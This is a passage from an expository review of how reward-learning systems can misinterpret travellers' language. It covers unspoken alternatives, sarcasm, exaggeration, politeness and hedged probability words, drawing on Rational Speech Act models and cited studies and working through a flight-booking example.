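People draw this kind of inference selectively. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) reanalysed several experiments on it in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*. In one experiment, everybody took "sometimes" to mean "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to mean "not hideous". Hu and colleagues propose that listeners rule out a stronger word to the extent that they expected the speaker to use it. The researchers estimated those expectations with the language models BERT and GPT-2.

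Across 1,363 sentences containing "some", people inferred "not all" more strongly where "all" was more predictable. Across different word pairs, the predictability of the exact stronger word mattered in only one of four datasets. The average predictability of words with similar meanings was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 in three of the four. They leave most of the variation unexplained, but suggest that listeners consider whether the speaker would have expressed an idea rather than whether they would have used a particular word.

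A learner that lists the phrases a speaker might use can easily read too much into what was not said. If its list also contains "extra legroom" and "a roomier seat" as separate entries, five requests for "the cheap one" lower the probability that the traveller cares about legroom to 0.02 instead of 0.10, even though the added phrases are just more ways to express the same wish. Choice theorists call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

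One remedy that Hu and colleagues discuss is to admit uncertainty about the list. The listener gives each possible list $A$ a probability and averages the conclusions:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u) = \sum_A P(A)\,P_{L_1}(w \mid u, A)$$

If the traveller is as likely as not to know about legroom, the average after five requests is 0.30. But this formula keeps $P(A)$ fixed, and the requests are also evidence about the list. In this model, even an indifferent traveller who knew about legroom would mention it 15% of the time, so many requests without a mention suggest that the traveller doesn't know about it. For a learner that takes this into account, the probability that the traveller cares about legroom is 0.42 after five requests and back up to 0.49 after 20. A perfectly reliable traveller never names a feature they don't care about, so their silence is weaker evidence about what they know, and the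 probability settles at 1/3.

A speaker also needs an occasion to use a phrase. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) studies how people learn which expressions a language doesn't allow, and concludes that an omission is informative only given a model of the situations in which someone could have produced the utterance. If every flight on the page has the same legroom, even a traveller who cares deeply about legroom has no reason to mention it, because it can't help them choose a flight.

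### Effort

A traveller may think of legroom and still not mention it because explaining takes effort or asking seems fussy. The cost term in the speaker's utility covers this. With a cost of 0.5 for mentioning legroom, five requests for "the cheap one" lower the probability only to 0.35. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes another way to model the same silence, using a salience prior. The speaker searches for phrases according to how easily they come to mind, then weighs them by how true and informative they are. A higher β makes the speaker avoid high-cost phrases more strongly, but doesn't necessarily make them think of more things to say.

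Researchers often measure a speaker's effort by the length of the utterance, but length may be a poor guide. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) took 309 sentences from telephone conversations, cut each one after its main verb, and had GPT-4o write other endings. Among endings with the same meaning, the speaker's own was the most predictable 53.4% of the time, against 16.5% by chance. It was the shortest only 28.6% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, length did not predict which of two such endings the speaker had used.

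On this evidence, effort depends more on a phrase's familiarity than on its length. "More seat pitch" is a short way to ask for more space between rows, but most travellers have never said it and many don't know the term. A learner that counts words would rate it as an easy request and infer too much from its absence.

### Extra words

People often say more than Grice's maxim of Quantity allows. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, had pairs of people play an online game in which one described an object and the other clicked on it. If the target is a small blue pin and the others are a big blue pin and a big red pin, "the small pin" is enough, yet speakers often add "blue". They add an unnecessary size much less often. Degen and colleagues found both tendencies in the 2,076 descriptions they analysed, and speakers added more unnecessary colours when the objects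 varied more in colour.

Degen and colleagues explain this by proposing that words fit objects to a degree. Suppose "small" fits a small pin with a value of 0.8 and "blue" fits a blue one with a value of 0.99, which they chose to match earlier data. A literal listener then picks the right pin with probability 0.48 after "small" and 0.50 after "small blue". That slight advantage is enough for a highly rational speaker to say "small blue" 79% of the time and "small" 21%. If the words were either true or false of each pin, both phrases would identify the right one perfectly and the speaker would have no reason to prefer the longer phrase. When the researchers fitted the model to their own data, the estimated penalty for an extra adjective was close to zero.

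When only one flight leaves early, a traveller who says "the early JetBlue flight" may be naming the airline because its logo is easy to spot, not because they prefer JetBlue.

What people leave out also depends on what is normal. In earlier studies that Degen and colleagues describe, speakers referring to the only banana present almost always mentioned its colour if it was blue, but never if it was yellow. Similarly, a traveller who takes a free cabin bag for granted won't ask for one, even if they would be furious not to get one.

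### The lists behind the mushroom and flight results

Neither of the main experiments on learning rewards from words could reveal the legroom error. In the mushroom study, participants chose what to say from menus, and the pragmatic listeners used the same options. Sumers and colleagues had cut the descriptions from 30 to 16 so that finding one would take about as much effort as finding an instruction, which removed most of the difference in effort that a real speaker would face.

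The flight customers typed freely, but they could all see the eight features, so nobody could be unaware of one. Lin and colleagues approximated the set of possible requests with short ones from the training data. They left out any that contained digits or had eight or more tokens (words or pieces of words). This excluded "i like the flight that is $64", which one player typed, and the long messages in which some players tried to describe all their preferences at once. The pragmatic model still did well, so a rough list can be good enough when it comes from people who know the same options as the speaker.

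### Choice-set misspecification

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) systematically studies what happens when a robot has the wrong list of the options a person chose from, using demonstrations instead of words. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

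They sorted the possible errors into five classes, according to how the robot's list differs from the person's and whether the best option is on both lists or only on the robot's. They left out cases in which the person chooses something the robot considered impossible, because the robot can then detect that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. In simulations, a person picked the best of the paths they had considered across a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred the reward from that path. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real list, and it is negative if the wrong list helps.

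| Best option is on | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | Too short | 0.04 |
| Both lists | Too long | −0.04 |
| Both lists | Some options missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Robot's list only | Too long | 0.23 |
| Robot's list only | Some options missing, some extra | 2.06 |

Each class had 24 runs, and the average regrets for the first three are too small to distinguish from zero. The last class has a much higher average. Such errors are usually harmless but can occasionally cause large losses. The median regret was zero in every class, and a single run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the last class's total.

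The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain, provided the person would choose the same option from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when each pair of lists is as likely as its swap. Either error can still do harm by itself, and the condition fails if the designer always lists too many options.

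The last class can be disastrous because the person's choice may be the worst option on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. A seat request can go wrong in a similar way. A tall traveller knows only of middle and aisle seats and asks for an aisle seat. The learner's list has aisle, front-row and exit-row seats but no middle ones. The room in a middle, aisle, front-row and exit-row seat is worth 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 respectively to someone who wants space, and nothing to someone who doesn't. With β at 3 and even prior odds, the request should raise the probability that the traveller wants space from 0.5 to 0.59. The learner lowers it to 0.18 because the aisle seat is the most cramped one on its list.

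Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large list, which makes the last class less likely. In the seat example, adding the missing middle seat only raises the learner's estimate from 0.18 to 0.22, because most of the error comes from the two seats the traveller had never heard of. In the legroom example, the error comes entirely from using a longer list.

The advice fits paths better than phrases for other reasons too. A grid has a limited number of sensible paths, but people can always reword a request or ask for something else, and each alternative added to the list gives the learner another omission to interpret. The safeguard against impossible choices also stops working with phrases, because any fixed list leaves out most real sentences and the learner would constantly fall back on its safe policy. What a speaker considers saying also depends on what they think the assistant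 can do, so someone who believes it only compares fares won't mention seats.

Even for demonstrations, the averages come from randomly chosen lists, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. When they tested one realistic bias, a person who considers only paths that end at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

### Alternatives written by language models

Language models can now write the list for each situation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, tested this on sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests an unusual killing because the speaker could have said "killed". Their system prompts GPT-3.5 for three natural ways to describe each possible event, and rules out an event if one of its descriptions is simpler than what the speaker said. The system chose the expected interpretation about 80% of the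 time. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the ordinary killing.

The language model was better at proposing alternatives than at judging them. In a separate test, the system often kept searching after finding a description that a human annotator considered sufficient. Newer models may judge better, but a reward learner also has to judge whether the traveller would have thought of a phrase. A language model trained on a lot of text about air travel will readily propose "more legroom" and "an exit row", so its lists are likely to be too long for travellers who know less.

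Existing measurements differ on how much the list of alternatives matters. In the guessing game of *On the Same Wavelength?*, pragmatic listeners did about equally well with better or worse alternatives, while speakers gave better clues when they had more alternatives. Utting and colleagues found a large effect. 53.4% of speakers' endings were the most predictable when compared with endings that made the same point, but only 15.2% were when compared with any plausible endings, partly because these lists were longer. A reward learner can't simply use the narrower kind of list, because building it requires already having identified what the speaker was trying to achieve.

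The guessing game probably understates the risk for reward learning. Its researchers suspect that the list made little difference because the literal listener was already confident, so pragmatic reasoning had little to change. In the legroom example, the literal meaning of "the cheap one" doesn't involve legroom, so everything the learner concludes about legroom comes from the list.

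## Sarcasm, irony and exaggeration

A traveller who dislikes layovers sees one on an itinerary and types "Great, another layover". A learner that takes the remark literally infers that the traveller likes layovers, so it gives them a positive reward weight when the weight should be negative. Each similar remark makes the learner more confident in this error.

Suppose the learner starts out 95% sure that the traveller dislikes layovers. As with "the JetBlue one", it assumes that speakers pick the fitting word 82% of the time, so each "great" multiplies the odds that the traveller likes layovers by 4.48. The learner's probability that the traveller likes them rises from 5% to 19% after one remark, 51% after two and 99% after five. But suppose people who dislike layovers greet them with this phrase 30% of the time, while the few who like them use it only 5% of the time because "another" sounds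 weary. Each remark should then divide the odds that the traveller likes layovers by six. After five remarks, the correct odds are about 150,000 to 1 that the traveller dislikes them.

Here the learner misjudges the direction of the evidence, not its strength, which was the mistake with the careless traveller. Smaller updates would therefore slow the error but not prevent it, as with the airline habit.

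The learner also does worse than if it had not listened. Suppose a traveller has weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on stops, and the learner is unsure only whether the weight on stops is −0.5 or +0.5. After four sarcastic remarks, the learner prefers a one-stop flight with a price of 0.6 to a nonstop one with a price of 0.2. Booking the one-stop flight lowers the traveller's reward by 0.9, and the layover may prompt more sarcasm. A learner that had ignored the remarks would have booked the nonstop flight.

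### Exaggeration

The basic RSA speaker never says anything false, because a literal listener who believes a falsehood gives the truth a probability of zero. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, removed this restriction by giving the speaker two things to communicate, a fact $x$ and a feeling $a$ about it. The speaker also has a goal $g$, which determines whether the fact, the feeling or both matter in this remark:

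$$P_{S_1}(u \mid x,a,g) \propto e^{-\mathrm{cost}(u)} \sum_{x',a'} \delta_{g(x,a)=g(x',a')}\,P_{L_0}(x',a' \mid u)$$

The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 when the pair $(x',a')$ matches the truth in the respects that matter to the speaker, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the probability that a literal listener gets those respects right, whatever else they get wrong. The pragmatic listener doesn't know the goal, so it considers all of them:

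$$P_{L_1}(x,a \mid u) \propto P(x)\,P(a \mid x) \sum_g P(g)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid x,a,g)$$

Suppose someone says that an electric kettle cost $10,000. A literal listener would believe the price and conclude that the buyer felt overcharged, so the remark works well for a speaker who only wants to convey that feeling. A pragmatic listener knows that kettles almost never cost that much, so it infers that the speaker was expressing a feeling and that the real price was lower.

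Kao and colleagues compared the model with people's interpretations of prices for kettles, watches and laptops. The correlation was 0.968 for the actual price and 0.775 for whether the buyer thought it too high, though people's judgements on the second question were noisier. People also inferred a stronger feeling from an exaggerated price than from an accurate one when the item had cost the same, so listeners get information from an exaggeration that they wouldn't get from the accurate price.

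The model relies on a prior over what things usually cost. When the researchers made every price equally likely, it no longer distinguished between kettles and laptops as people do. A reward learner would need a similar prior over preferences. If a traveller says "I'd pay a thousand dollars to skip that layover", a learner without information about what people normally pay might spend $900 on a nonstop flight. A learner that assigns too little probability to anyone paying that much will treat the statement as exaggeration even when an executive means it. Both learners correctly infer that the speaker wants to skip the layover, but misjudge how much.

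### Irony

The same model can't explain irony if it represents feelings as only good or bad. Someone who hates the weather has no reason to call it amazing, because a literal listener would get both the weather and the feeling wrong. *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* (Kao and Goodman, 2015) solved this by adding arousal, the strength of a feeling. "Amazing" and "terrible" both express strong feelings, so a speaker who mainly wants to convey how strongly they feel can use either.

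They kept the equations above, with a rationality parameter set to 1, and let the speaker address one of three questions: what the weather is like, whether the speaker's feeling about it is good or bad, or how strong that feeling is. The probabilities for the three questions that best fitted people's judgements were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The table applies them to a traveller who has strong feelings about layovers and can call one either "great" or "terrible".

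| Question the traveller is answering | Probability | Says "great" if they dislike layovers | Says "great" if they like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the layover like? | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the feeling good or bad? | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| How strong is the feeling? | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A learner that starts with a 95% probability that the traveller dislikes layovers still assigns 83% after hearing an ironic "great", even though its speaker model treats the word as four times as likely from someone who likes layovers. It gets the right answer only because its prior was strong enough. With a prior below 80%, it would have taken the remark literally.

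This matters more for rewards than for weather, because a reward learner uses its conclusion from one remark as the prior for the next, whereas Kao and Goodman model a single remark about weather that both people can see. After three sarcastic remarks, the probability that the traveller dislikes layovers falls to 23%, so the learner again gets the sign of the reward wrong. To avoid this, the model would have to include the fact that people who dislike layovers say "Great, another layover" more often than people who like them, which doesn't follow from the meaning of "great".

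The experiment also shows how much the prior contributes. Forty-nine people rated the weather in nine pictures, and 59 others judged what a speaker looking at each picture meant by remarks such as "The weather is terrible".

| Model | Weather | Good or bad feeling | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the remark, uses the picture | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
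| Good or bad feelings only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Full model | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The figures are correlations with people's judgements. The full model has the highest correlation, and it doesn't just repeat its prior, since in simulations it took "The weather is ok" to mean neutral weather even when the prior favoured amazing weather. But a model that ignores the words achieves most of that correlation, because the pictures largely show what the weather is like. A reward learner has no picture showing what a traveller wants.

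### Rhetorical strategies

Working out why somebody is being ironic can be difficult, since the motive might be humour, annoyance or habit. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, leave the motive out and model the rhetorical strategy $r$ instead, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. Each strategy has a function $f_r$ that gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well a meaning $m$ fits an utterance in context $c$:

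$$P_{L_0}(m \mid c,u,r) \propto f_r(c,m,u)\,P(m \mid c)$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid m,c,r) \propto P_{L_0}(m \mid c,u,r)^{\beta}\,P(u \mid c)$$

The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' theorem under each strategy, then averages the results by how likely each strategy is:

$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u) = \sum_r P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u,r)\,P(r \mid c,u)$$

If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, $f_{\text{irony}}$ is 1 for terrible weather and 0 for amazing weather. The more strongly the listener suspects that the speaker is being ironic, the more probability it therefore gives to terrible weather.

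On the weather data, the model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.128 for the earlier irony model. On the price data they differed by 0.047, compared with 0.044 for the earlier model. The model had considerable help in gaining its small advantage on weather, since Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues trained a neural network on part of the same data to supply $f_r$ and took the probability of irony from participants' own ratings.

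In the layover example, that probability is the whole answer. If the traveller either likes or dislikes layovers and irony always reverses the meaning, then the probability that they dislike layovers is exactly the probability that they are being ironic. To estimate it, the learner needs to know how common the dislike is and how often people express it ironically:

$$P(\text{irony} \mid \text{"great"}) = \frac{i\,d}{i\,d + h\,(1-d)}$$

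Here $d$ is the share of people who dislike layovers, $i$ is how often they say "great" anyway, and $h$ is how often people who like layovers say it. With $d$ at 0.95, $i$ at 0.3 and $h$ at 0.8, the probability of irony is 88%. If the learner treats irony as rare and sets $i$ to 0.02, the probability drops to 32%. If the learner has no information about how people feel about layovers and sets $d$ to 0.5, the probability drops to 27%, so either error makes the literal reading more likely than the ironic one.

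Even with correct figures, the learner can mistake sincerity for sarcasm. Some travellers enjoy a long stop in a new city, and when one of them sincerely says "Great, another layover", the learner still assigns an 88% probability to sarcasm. The prior that helps the learner recognise sarcasm also makes it misinterpret sincere statements from people with unusual tastes, whose preferences it most needs to learn from their words.

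Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they used language models to supply the probabilities. They tested 25 ironic remarks, such as a teacher calling a pupil who had failed an exam "really sharp", and 25 sincere ones. With Mistral-7B, now an old model, a literal listener gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.48 for ironic remarks and 0.95 for sincere ones. The best strategy-aware listener raised the probability for ironic remarks above 0.8 but lowered it for sincere ones to 0.77, because Mistral gave literal speech a probability of only 0.55 even when the remark was sincere. With these figures, the change helps on average only if roughly a third or more of all remarks are ironic.

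### Sentiment as evidence of reward

A learner can skip the speaker's reasoning altogether and treat the emotional tone of a remark as a measurement of reward. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tested this in a game where one player collects coloured shapes and another, who can see what they are worth, sends advice by chat. Their program works out what each message is about, which could be the learner's last route, a route it should have taken, or a feature such as "pink". It then scores the tone with VADER, an off-the-shelf sentiment tool. For a message about features $\mathbf{f}$ with sentiment $\zeta$, it assumes that

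$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top} w,\ \sigma^2)$$

The sentiment equals the total reward of those features plus random noise. The program then infers the weights $w$ by Bayesian linear regression. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and "Not a good move" scored −10.

The method worked with people who were sincerely trying to teach. Over ten levels with live teachers, the literal version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a version with extra pragmatic rules earned 42.8%. Human learners earned 44.3%, but they could also see their score.

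Sarcasm would break the central assumption. Suppose "Great, another layover" scores +17 and refers only to layovers. With the program's settings (a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of 0.5), this remark moves the estimated weight to +16.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Plain complaints can correct the sign, because the estimate approaches the average sentiment as remarks accumulate. If plain complaints score −10, the estimate will eventually have the wrong sign when more than about 37% of the traveller's complaints are sarcastic. Below that share the sign is right, but the learner underestimates how much the traveller minds layovers.

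One of the pragmatic rules could also make the program mistake a complaint for approval. Players often named something without saying whether it was good, as in "pink circles", and usually meant that it was. The program therefore gave neutral messages a score of +15, so it would count a tired traveller who types only "another layover" as pleased. The recorded games included messages from teachers frustrated that their learner wasn't listening, which is when sarcasm seems most likely, but Sumers and colleagues did not test the effect of sarcasm separately.

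A little sarcasm can also do a lot of damage where real praise is rare. In the WildChat sample described earlier, the language model that sorted the messages found 17 times as much criticism as praise. If one in 35 critical messages were sarcastic and the model mistook those for praise, half of the apparent praise would be complaints.

### What current language models recognise

No study appears to have measured how much sarcasm distorts an inferred reward. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether language models recognise non-literal speech. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kettle experiment with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' estimates of the items' usual prices correlated with people's at about 0.9. Yet the models tended to take exaggerated prices literally, and their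 interpretations correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. Giving Gemini a worked example of reasoning about the speaker's possible goals and the usual prices raised its correlation from 0.37 to 0.60. Newer models have replaced these, but the results show that a learner can have the right prior and fail to use it.

Models vary widely in how well they detect written sarcasm. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 inexpensive models sort invented posts about research papers into five categories. On average, they identified 52% of the sarcastic posts and 93% to 96% of the posts in each other category. One sarcastic post used the words "deeply impressed" about a teaching method that had raised exam results by 0.8 points out of 100, and 48 of the models took this for genuine praise. Of 500 harder sarcastic posts, several Gemini models and Llama 4 Maverick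 identified every one, while the small Llama 3.2 3B identified 4%.

The high scores probably overstate how well a reward learner would do. Haman kept only posts that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled the same way, which removed the ambiguous cases. The instructions also listed "sarcastic critique" as a possible answer, which signalled that a post might be sarcastic. The posts themselves included the facts that revealed the sarcasm, whereas "Great, another layover" contains no evidence of what the traveller thinks of layovers.

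Irony is one way to break Grice's maxims, and *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests others. Three language models, each able to see one side of a block structure, told a fourth model how to build it. False instructions did the most harm, followed by irrelevant, long-winded and ambiguous ones. GPT-5.4-mini carried out more legal moves than an older model, but its moves were no more correct. Asking the builder to check messages against Grice's maxims helped in one pairing of models and made no clear difference in another. The false instructions were mistakes with no hidden meaning, so the study tests how models cope with broken maxims but not whether they understand deliberate flouting.

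Hearing a speaker's tone of voice may not make a model better at telling sarcasm from sincerity. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. Given audio as well as text for the English clips, Qwen3-Omni caught about 15% more of the sarcastic remarks but mistook about 20% more of the sincere ones for sarcasm. Where sarcasm is rarer than in a sitcom, the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra correct detections.

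The model tended to follow a stereotype that high pitch and irregular pauses signal sarcasm, although the sarcastic English clips were on average lower in pitch than the sincere ones. When Chen and colleagues altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere remarks, models labelled up to 60% of them sarcastic, and the same alteration misled Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A voice assistant could therefore mistake a traveller's high, excited "Great, a nonstop flight!" for sarcasm and learn to avoid nonstop flights.

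## Hedges, politeness and conventions that differ between groups

An assistant proposes an itinerary with a long layover, and the traveller replies, "It's fine, maybe a bit long." The traveller might slightly prefer a shorter trip, or might dread the layover but not want to sound rude. Unlike a sarcastic "great", the reply shows that the traveller has something against the layover, but it doesn't show how much they mind. The assistant needs to know that to decide how much to pay for a nonstop flight.

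### Informing, being kind and appearing kind

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extend RSA to speakers who care about the listener's feelings. Their simpler speaker has two goals:

$$U(u,s) = \varphi \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\varphi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s' \mid u)}[V(s')] - \mathrm{cost}(u)$$

Here $s$ is the speaker's real opinion, and $V(s)$ is how pleasant that opinion would be to hear. The first term rewards the speaker for informing the listener and the second for pleasing them. The weight $\varphi$ sets the balance.

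Suppose the traveller is equally likely to strongly dislike the itinerary (a value of 0), mildly dislike it (1) or like it (2). A literal listener who hears "It's too long" gives these opinions probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 after "It's fine, maybe a bit long", and 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 after "It's great". With β at 3 and no costs, a pragmatic learner that knows $\varphi$ concludes the following.

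| Weight on informing | Strong dislike, after "too long" | Strong dislike, after "maybe a bit long" | Likes it, after "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 13% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 30% | 49% |

Blunt criticism remains good evidence at every weight on informing, because a wish to be kind can't explain it. Praise becomes much weaker evidence as that weight drops. When the weight drops from 1 to 0.3, the average reward the learner infers falls from 1.99 to 1.22 after "great" and from 1.01 to 0.79 after the hedge.

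The full model adds a third goal, which is to give the listener a particular impression of the speaker's priorities:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s' \mid u)}[V(s')] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_{L_1}(\varphi \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u)$$

The listener $L_1$ now infers both the opinion and $\varphi$. In the example, the listener starts by treating three values of $\varphi$ as equally likely: 1 (purely honest), 0.3 (a mixture) and 0 (purely kind). It gives the mixture a probability of 22% after "too long", 35% after "great" and 37% after the hedge. A traveller who wants to seem both honest and kind therefore has a reason to hedge, whatever they think of the itinerary.

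Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, who chose what a character called Ann would say about, for example, Bob's poem. Ann's aim was to be informative, kind or both. When the poem was bad and Ann had both aims, people favoured indirect phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 92% without the self-presentation goal. The fitted weight on kindness was 0.02 when Ann aimed to be informative, 0.11 when she had both aims and 0.31 when she aimed to be kind. In all three conditions, the weight on self-presentation was larger than the weight on kindness or informativeness, so even speakers who aimed only to be informative seemed to manage the impression they gave.

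These weights describe people talking to the author of a poem. If travellers worry less about hurting a program's feelings, a learner that used the same weights would mistake their sincere praise for politeness hiding dislike. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits the same model to language models as speakers, so it measures how tactful they are rather than how well they allow for tact in others.

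### Doubt and tact

People say "maybe" when they are unsure what they want, and also when they are sure but want to put it gently. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine a doctor saying that they would "possibly" develop insomnia or deafness, which are about equally common there. 60% thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia.

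People who interpreted "possibly" in "possibly deaf" as tact put the probability of deafness at about 0.74, compared with 0.55 for those who interpreted it as doubt, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.61). The 295 people who interpreted it as doubt in both cases gave almost identical probabilities for the two conditions. In an earlier study, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that "possibly" and "probably" also suggest higher probabilities when they soften a criticism or an imposition.

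Speakers soften bad news, but not consistently. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, had 132 Americans tell an imaginary friend about a 50% risk that a car would break down or that shares would lose value. About 42% of the reasons they gave for their wording were tact or fear of blame. In the car scenario, 51% of tactful speakers chose a phrase that understated the risk, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to inform. But 29% of the tactful speakers overstated it. A learner that strengthened every polite remark by a fixed amount would overcorrect for many people.

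The two kinds of hedge also call for different bookings. Suppose a nonstop flight costs more than one with a layover, and the extra money is worth 0.6 to the traveller. A tactful traveller knows that a layover would reduce their comfort by 1 on the same scale. A doubtful traveller has never had a long layover and is equally likely to find that it reduces their comfort by 1 or not at all.

If the traveller is doubtful, the learner should book one layover and see how it goes, since the experience will settle the doubt. The total loss over ten trips then averages 3.2, compared with 6 for ten nonstop flights, so mistaking doubt for tact adds 2.8. If the traveller is tactful, ten nonstop flights are the best choice. A tactful traveller may still hedge after a layover, saying it was "fine, maybe a bit tiring". If the learner again mistakes this for doubt, it will book another layover. Ten layovers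 bring a total loss of 10, which is 4 more than ten nonstop flights.

### How likely is "probable"?

Even when a hedge expresses honest uncertainty, people disagree about how much. In an online quiz for Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), 5,174 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of their answers.

| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th to 90th percentile |
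|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 71.4 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15–60 |

The quiz was about events, but a learner needs similar figures for statements about choices, such as "I'd probably take the nonstop". If the traveller means that they would choose it with probability $p$, the noisily rational choice rule implies that the nonstop is worth $\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta$ more to them than the alternative. With β at 3, that is 0.14 if "probably" means 60% and 0.58 if it means 85%, so the same word can indicate a preference about four times as strong. If "I might take the nonstop" can mean anything from 15% to 60%, the value ranges from −0.58 to 0.14, and the learner can't be sure which flight the traveller prefers.

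Knowing whether a speaker is American or British barely helps an AI interpret words like "probable". In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that Americans taking a quiz on such words gave estimates only about 1.03 times as high as Britons did. For "probable" that is a difference of roughly two percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 12 between individuals. But most of the participants were well-educated native speakers of English, so the quiz can't measure how much usage differs between languages.

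Language models interpret expressions of probability roughly as the average person does. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, and compared the answers with a benchmark from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. But some people read "possible" as near zero and others as near 50%, so few of them mean 37%, and a learner that used that figure would misunderstand most speakers.

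This test presented each word alone. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they believed the statement it qualified. The effect was much weaker in people. A reward learner with this bias would count its prior twice. If its prior was that travellers prefer nonstop flights, it would read "probably" as stronger when a traveller was talking about a nonstop, then combine that inflated reading with the same prior.

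### When people withhold information

Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs. Keenan (1976), in *The universality of conversational postulates*, argued from Malagasy conversation that this expectation is not universal. In one of her examples, someone asks where a person's mother is and is told that she is either in the house or at the market. An English-speaking listener would usually infer that the speaker doesn't know which. According to Keenan, Malagasy listeners usually don't, because they don't assume as a basic norm that speakers will give them the information they need. Having new information brings prestige, so people are reluctant to give it away.

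Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, objected that people can break a maxim regularly and still rely on it. If withholding information earns the speaker prestige, listeners must notice that the speaker could have said more, which requires some expectation of how much people normally say. Prince also points out that, by Keenan's own account, speakers follow the maxim when the information is easy to obtain. Attardo, in *Are socio-pragmatics and (Neo)-Gricean pragmatics incompatible?*, likewise argues that people everywhere can reason about speakers in the same way and reach different conclusions. Unlike Grice, *Conversational maxims as social norms* treats the maxims as norms that a group maintains by approval and disapproval, which makes it easier to explain why they might vary.

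Prince's objection defends Grice convincingly, but a learner with the wrong speaker model can still misread people. Suppose a traveller says, "Either the morning or the evening flight." A learner trained on people who volunteer their preferences infers that the traveller doesn't mind which. But if the traveller comes from a community where people keep their preferences to themselves, the remark is weak evidence of indifference. Learners for the two communities can both use Bayes' theorem, but they need different probabilities for what an indifferent person and a choosy one would say.

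Keenan's evidence is ethnographic, and Prince only reinterpreted the same examples, so neither offers an effect size. A learner also should not apply the finding to all Malagasy speakers. *Norm-makers, norm-breakers* (Keenan, 1974) reports that women in a small community on Madagascar's central plateau often broke a norm against direct affront, while men dominated situations that called for indirectness.

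### "Quite" and "very" in Britain and the United States

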